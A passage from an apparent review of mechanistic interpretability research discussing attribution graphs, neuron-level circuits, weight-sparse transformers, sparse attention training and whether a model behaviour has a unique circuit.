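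The disagreement is partly about words. A model that finds the approximate size and the last digit of a sum, then combines them, is following a procedure that works for many sums, even if it does so with thousands of overlapping rules. The same computation can look like one algorithm to a researcher who studies directions that represent numbers, and like a collection of heuristics to one who uses neurons or features as nodes.

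### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is a rough personal judgement, and the published case studies come from the successes. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The largest omission is probably attention. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The older account of induction heads explains that the model did so because "Sally" had previously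 followed "Aunt". Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem, since the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right option but not how it identified that option.

Error terms can also hide the important part of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware using scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they miss cases where the model's answer depends on suppressing a feature.

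The features also don't always correspond to the concepts a reader would choose. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand hides this problem in the diagrams but makes it harder to check whether the same mechanism works across prompts.

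Finally, the transcoder may reach the right activations by a different route from the model. In one prompt about capitals, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder removed this chain, which made the graph easier to read but possibly less accurate. When the researchers changed activations in both the original model and the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

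### Returning to plain neurons

A circuit made of the model's own neurons avoids some of these problems because it needs no second network and has no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoder features on all their measures. But they selected neurons by activation, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that they never ran their gradient-based tracing on plain neurons.

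That paper's comparison uses subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had represented an MLP block by its output vector, which mixes the neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also switched to RelP, an attribution method that holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on the current prompt and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

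The connections were less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. A list of 200 important neurons therefore doesn't give a readable diagram of how they connect.

The researchers also traced how the instruction-tuned Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in Haiku with transcoder features. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way, but changing those of the "state" group did not. The match with Haiku is less surprising because the neurons were chosen by their descriptions, but the interventions are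 independent evidence. Intervening on just one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

By late 2026, some researchers were questioning whether superposition had ever been a good reason to abandon neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped introduce the idea of superposition with the example of a car feature spread across dog neurons. Cammarata now calls that example a misreading, because no later neuron reads the supposed combination back out.

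A neuron's effects may also be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in two unrelated prompts. One is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both, the neuron adds "John" to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a circuit made of interpretable neurons isn't necessarily small.

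The number of neurons a model needs on each token is also large. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. As model size increased in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold, so, as with edges, a smaller percentage doesn't mean there is less to understand.

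### Turning "Scar" into "Simba"

Goodfire has also shown that removing a small group of neurons can change a model's answer. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 neurons found in an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", the film's main character. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

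This shows that the group matters for the riddle, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether others could have the same effect. Yavuz examined these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

Yavuz's first experiment showed that the usual controls can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capitals, and Yavuz chose the 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage. Setting them to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. By the standards of most demonstrations, these neurons would count as part of a circuit for capitals.

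Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the logit difference barely changed. The neurons had almost the same activations on every question. The model evidently relies on this constant signal, but there is no sign that the neurons carry information about Paris or any other particular answer. A comparison with random neurons can't reveal this, because it only shows that the chosen group matters more than most.

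The second experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of 12 neurons at the final token into the run on the full question. An answer counts as flipped if the model then gives the first token of the intermediate answer ("Simba") a higher logit than the first token of the right answer ("Scar"). The last column of the table counts questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer.

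| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Questions with separate flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1–6 neurons, median 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1–8 neurons, median 2 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1–7 neurons, median 2 | 7 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. In 21 of the 28 successful cases, patching four or fewer of the chosen neurons was enough to flip it. An exhaustive search picked out these subsets as the best, so an arbitrary four would usually do worse. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest successful subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

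Unlike the group in the first experiment, these 12 neurons had little effect on questions other than their own. But the patch works partly just by disrupting the right answer. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question had roughly half the effect of copying them from the matching first step. The models also tended to give the intermediate answer when they failed a two-step question without any intervention. An answer of "Simba" may therefore partly reflect what a model tends to answer when the second step fails, and this could apply to Goodfire's example too. Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, because the 32-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware.

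Separate flipping subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher one. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. A similar pattern would arise if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into three separate flipping groups. If it starts at 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap.

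In Yavuz's models, the scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the subsets' effects fairly well. Two separate subsets that each flip an answer could therefore belong to one mechanism that is stronger than that question requires.

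## Models trained to have sparse connections

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. This makes circuits hard to draw even when they contain few neurons, as with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can train a model to have few connections from the start instead of searching a dense one, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

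### Forcing most weights to zero

Their models resemble GPT-2 and usually have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, where a channel is one coordinate of a vector. The training text is Python code generated by GPT-4 models. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the entries, choosing the largest in absolute size, and set the rest to zero.

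For example, if the share of weights kept is a half, a row with the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight that has been set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share kept starts at 100% and usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many of them. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the model. They add one dense part, a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't have to store this information.

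### Measuring circuit size

Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight. The edge counts therefore can't be compared with those for GPT-2 small, where an edge carries one component's whole output to another.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is either in the circuit for every prompt and token position or out of it entirely.

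Gao and colleagues set each removed node to its average value over the whole training distribution, whereas Wang and colleagues' test averaged over only the task's own prompts. Gao and colleagues avoided activation patching because it can miss part of a circuit. In one task, for example, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that carries the name.

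The researchers pruned a sparse model and a dense model with similar pretraining loss until both reached the same task loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Some of this difference is expected because the sparse model has fewer edges to begin with. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model that keeps 1% of its weights would have about one. Removing the circuits from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

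### Closing a string with the right quote mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and likewise for single quotes. In this task the opening token is `("` or `('`, and the model has to predict `")` or `')`. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit in four steps:

1. The embedding puts double quotes in one residual channel and single quotes in another.
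2. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these channels. One produces a signal that is positive for either kind of quote, and the other a signal that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the final token is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote and ignores the tokens in between.
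4. The head copies the value to the final position, where a positive number favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

With invented numbers, the two neurons could produce these signals:

| Token | Any quote (key) | Type of quote (value) |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

If the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening token, it writes 0.9 for a double quote and −0.9 for a single quote.

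The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, small enough to draw in full. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are not used in this task. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. A longer list dilutes the signal, so the model should mistake some long nested lists for flat ones. For example, two open brackets in 100 tokens give an average of 0.02, which is lower than the 0.05 from a flat list with one open bracket in 20 tokens. The researchers found that the unpruned model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit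 than its readability, because nobody had used this failure to find the circuit.

The circuits interpreted by hand were chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes with several functions.

### What sparsity costs

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same lowers the loss and also makes the circuits smaller. The connections can then be arranged in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

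Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. The researchers think that better software would help but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect to train frontier models this way.

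They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, a small "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as hybrid runs that start in one model, switch to the other partway through, and still match the dense model's predictions.

In one test, the researchers took a prompt with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote. They translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit to the channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The two models evidently represent some of the same information in corresponding places. However,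 the researchers tested only two hand-picked channels in four-layer models, and steering a dense model this way doesn't show that it computes the answer with the same circuit.

### Readable but perhaps unfaithful

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by Jacob Drori from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the main results. Drori trained three sparse models and one dense model, each with two layers, on simple stories, and pruned them on three tasks. The first was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". The second was to produce a pronoun that matched the first of two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The third was to choose between a question mark and a full stop.

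Sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, while OpenAI counted edges, so the advantage of sparse training doesn't come only from OpenAI's counting method.

The circuits also looked readable, but four tests suggested that they often differ from what the model does:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10.
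- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token. This worked because the circuit had kept only value channels that are active on names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing.
- **Changed roles.** One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning.
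- **Different generalisation.** Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 81% of such same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that nearly always got same-gender sentences wrong.

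An optimised mask can build a computation that the model wasn't using. Drori found that rescaling of the residual stream, which also accounts for some self-repair, contributes to this by magnifying the few signals that remain after pruning. Holding the scale at its original values only partly fixes the problem. It made the circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

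These tests don't show how often OpenAI's circuits have the same faults, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed around 100 nodes. Drori also saw the results as a problem with the pruning method, not necessarily with sparse training. The bracket circuit at least passed a test on the unpruned model, evidence of a kind that Drori's circuits lacked.

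A commenter who appears to be from the OpenAI team praised the work and called the evidence about nodes and attention patterns "very crisp". They were surprised that setting removed nodes to zero had given smaller circuits, since the team had generally found the opposite. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that replacing removed nodes with their average values is an imperfect test, and that using values from other text made the test much harder to pass.

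Another commenter proposed letting an adversary maximise the loss by choosing which discarded nodes to ablate. A circuit that works only because the effects of its omissions cancel out should then fail.

### Testing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than pruned circuits. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

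To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
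| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no simple description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Limiting how many neurons are active can also make circuits smaller. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12. However, each circuit explains one prediction rather than a whole task, and attention, which isn't part of the circuit, keeps running. The model has five layers, so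 at most 40 neurons can be active at any token, which makes small circuits much easier to find.

### Starting from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, first released in December 2025, make an existing model sparser by further training. They remove links between token positions instead of weights. In each head, a gate decides whether position *i* can receive anything from position *j*:

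$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention weight, $v_j$ is the value at position *j*, and $g_{ij}$ is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. The function σ turns the match between query and key into a probability. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen target. When the loss falls below the target, the pressure to close gates increases.

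| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The sparse OLMo's benchmark results stayed close to the original model's. Its loss rose slightly, which means that the geometric mean of the probability it gives the correct next token fell by about 5%.

Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads by patching them one at a time and kept as many of the top-ranked heads as they needed to explain 90% of the logit difference. On a copying task, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. The reduction in links is less surprising, since the training had closed most of them. For each model, the researchers reported results from whichever method, zero or mean ablation,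 gave the smallest circuits, which is much like the choice that Drori came to doubt.

Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which don't normally show why information moves between tokens. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the connection from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. With so few heads, the researchers could trace which features shaped the heads' queries and keys.

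These circuits were found in the retrained model, though. The nine copying heads may be the essential part of the original 61, or the extra training may have produced a new arrangement. The two models could have similar loss in either case.

Deleting weights after a model is trained doesn't seem to make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on an image classifier. Circuits in the original model contained 19.8% of its nodes. After 70% of the weights were deleted, that share was about one percentage point higher.

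In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote each weight matrix of GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse ones. This creates intermediate units that each read from and write to only a few channels. After a little fine-tuning, the rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (26.8 million). The rewriting used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch.

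Circuits in the two models were about equally good on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On name completion and Python documentation, removing the circuits made the rewritten model's answers worse, but it did almost no harm to the from-scratch model's answers, or even improved them. But the from-scratch model kept about 32% of its weights and had no limit on its activations, so it was far less sparse than OpenAI's best examples. Its failure on two tasks is therefore weak evidence about how models trained with OpenAI's full method would do.

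## Whether one behaviour has only one subgraph

Even in a network with two internal nodes, a search that returns one circuit can miss others that are just as good.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such a network. The input is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals the input. As in the earlier toy circuits, setting just one node to 0 leaves the output correct because the other still copies the input. Three circuits are perfectly faithful: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, which no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break.

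More ordinary runs won't help either. A different experiment does, which is to force one node to 1 when the input is 0:

| | Output on ordinary runs | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | Equals the input | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Equals the input | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Equals the input | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | Equals the input | 1 | 1 |

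Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network every time. This answer is unique, but it is larger than the smallest faithful circuit, so a search for the smallest one will always return half the mechanism. The example is easy because the researcher already knows which nodes to force. In a large model, redundant parts may be active only in some contexts, and finding the experiments that separate them is hard.

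### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers listed the network's subgraphs and tested whether each could compute XOR alone. For each one that could, they listed the logic gates its neurons might represent. Many subgraphs computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

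They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These give the same output for every input but have different intermediate steps. To test whether some neurons hold the result of a particular step, a researcher replaces the neurons' activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each passed this test perfectly in several places.

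This is a more serious problem than the two-node example, because several incompatible explanations remained even after interventions on the internal steps. Evidently, more than one algorithm can get a perfect score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that exhaustive studies of toy models have found many explanations even for random networks.

Two layers of three neurons are more than XOR needs, though, so some redundancy is expected. A language model has far more parts, but it has to use them for many tasks.

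### Two subgraphs for choosing the name

Chen and colleagues looked for rival subgraphs in GPT-2 small on the name task. They began with DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the edges and sets the removed ones to zero. After finding one subgraph, *R*, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\text{overlap penalty} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here *E* is the set of all edges, $l_e$ is the trainable number that controls edge *e*, and σ converts $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1. The higher this value, the more likely the search is to keep the edge.

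This produced two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each scored the right name higher in every test sentence. They share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5–11% and got at least 91% of the answers right.

The subgraph found also varies with the search's random starting point. In 20 searches that differed only in that starting point, the name subgraphs averaged 987 edges but had just 20 in common. With the penalty, the subgraphs from 20 searches had 11 edges in common.

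However, when the researchers kept only the edges common to their subgraphs, 11 edges were enough to get more than 90% of the names right. Each subgraph therefore seems to contain a tiny shared part that can do most of the task, along with hundreds of edges that vary from search to search. The overlap score is still low because it counts every edge equally.

### A subgraph with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 edges for the smallest working subset and found a chain of three. It runs from the embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, the chain picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

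This result is strange because head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. The likely explanation is that the chain leaves out everything that feeds the head's queries and keys, so the head attends about equally to every token. It then lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice. If so, the chain produces the right answer because the head behaves differently in it than in the full model.

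The researchers argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This difference is hard to explain because the edges form a chain, which a single cut already breaks.

They also searched for subgraphs without the three edges. On the full task, no subgraph they found got above 80%. When they split the task by name order and searched each half separately, they found sparse subgraphs that worked well. But splitting the task makes it much easier. If "Mary" always comes first, a subgraph can solve every sentence by repeating the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice. So each half has solutions that avoid the three edges, but those solutions may not do the original task.

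### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many subgraphs. They assume each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, so a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. These contributions are superposed in the same space, and different sets of edges can add up to almost the same total.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. Suppose the task depends on two numbers, each rounded to one of 100 levels. That allows only 10,000 possible results, so at least 19 of the sets of edges must give the same result. If the model's top answer leads by a large enough margin, the small differences hidden by rounding won't change the prediction. And if enough sets give the same result, two of them must have little overlap.

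However, the number of possible results grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof treats each component's whole output as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁶ subgraphs of any fixed size. If each result is one number per prompt, again rounded to 100 levels, the proof guarantees that two subgraphs match on at most 22 prompts. It also assumes that the subgraphs match the full model, and proves only that two of them match each other. The theorem therefore describes how duplicates could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

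### Whether the search builds what it finds

Drori's nonsense pronoun rule and the random speech network showed that a learned mask can assemble a computation the model doesn't normally use. The same could have happened on the name task.

Chen and colleagues describe their subgraphs as "already present and active during standard model operation". If the two were independent routes, like A and B in the two-node network, the second should still produce the behaviour after the first is removed. But when the researchers removed the first, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remained. The second subgraph is therefore not an independent route. Either it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

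The training objective also strongly affects how much the circuits overlap. With edge pruning, which also learns a mask, the least similar pair of name circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Many subgraphs can favour the right name, but fewer can also reproduce the rest of the model's predictions.

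Training a mask can't be the only cause of the variation, because ACDC doesn't train one and its results vary too. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. These circuits overlapped much more than the DiscoGP subgraphs did, but they were still far from identical.

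Conmy and colleagues searched scrambled models as a control. Doing the same with DiscoGP would show how easily it finds a thousand-edge solution in a network that never learned English. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this control into a significance test. If none of 20 randomised networks gives a result as good as the trained network's, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

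### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In their task, a model sees five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but the words differed in how often they occur in the training data. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, and the fifth mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

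| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits did almost as well on other word-frequency bands as on their own. Circuits from the same band had slightly more similar edges, but this is weak evidence that models copy rare and common words differently. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In every model above 70M parameters, the output then matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Values from a prompt in the same band did no better.

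The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits found on the two more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

The circuits also shared a stable core of edges, if the core is defined loosely. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. The strict core, made up of edges found in all five, recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Heads were more stable than edges. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended to the target as induction heads do were part of the strict core.

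These results are fairly good evidence that copying depends on a small part of the model. The previous-token and induction heads appear repeatedly, but an exact list of edges from one search shouldn't be treated as the mechanism. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The experiments didn't include mask-learning searches, which produced the largest differences on the name task.

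### Keeping a node's other connections

How researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later inputs and the circuit includes three of those edges. An edge-level test keeps the clean signal only on those three, but a source-level test keeps it on all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit. A source-level test therefore can't distinguish two circuits that use the same heads but different edges.

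Makou and colleagues scored the strict core, a deliberately incomplete circuit, both ways. The 85-point gap mentioned earlier comes from the largest model, where accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. The full circuits in that model already scored 88% at the edge level, so source-level scoring could add at most 12 points. But a researcher who used only source-level scoring would think the strict core was nearly complete.

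### Checking that the tests can find a difference

A test that finds no difference between circuits is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after the other. In six models, ablations confirmed that the first rule depended on attention heads and the second on MLPs.

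The same procedure then found a clear difference. Edge overlap averaged 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. When tested on the other rule, a circuit chose correctly 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This makes the copying results more convincing, but a split between attention and MLPs is very easy to detect, and the tests might still miss two routes that share many components.

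### Noisy estimates and real alternatives

Two searches can disagree because several subgraphs explain the behaviour equally well, or because the search measured the edges badly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish these two cases. More data or better measurements should reduce the measurement error, but any equally good subgraphs would remain equally good even with unlimited data.

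In GPT-2 small, patching a single edge had an effect that varied between prompts, typically with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With EAP, which estimates the effect from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

In an invented example, two edges have average effects of 1.0 and 0.9, and the circuit has room for only one. If each edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts and the errors are independent, a search on 100 prompts will choose the stronger edge about 92% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.5, that falls to 68%. With 10,000 prompts, the search will almost always choose the stronger edge in either case. But if two edges are as evenly matched as A and B in the two-node network, the search can't tell them apart however many prompts it uses.

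The researchers then resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search with EAP-IG. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.56. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

Some of Méloux and colleagues' more dramatic examples provide little evidence about uniqueness. When they varied the search settings on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the name circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. These circuits all fail to explain the behaviour, so they can't show that it has several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-uniqueness but doesn't prove it, and they leave measuring each one's share to future work.

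Makou and colleagues' copying circuits suggest that searches find different subgraphs partly because several subgraphs work and partly because the search is noisy. In the largest model, only about a quarter of the edges appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. Keeping the edges that most searches agreed on raised accuracy by about five points, as expected if some of the variation is noise.

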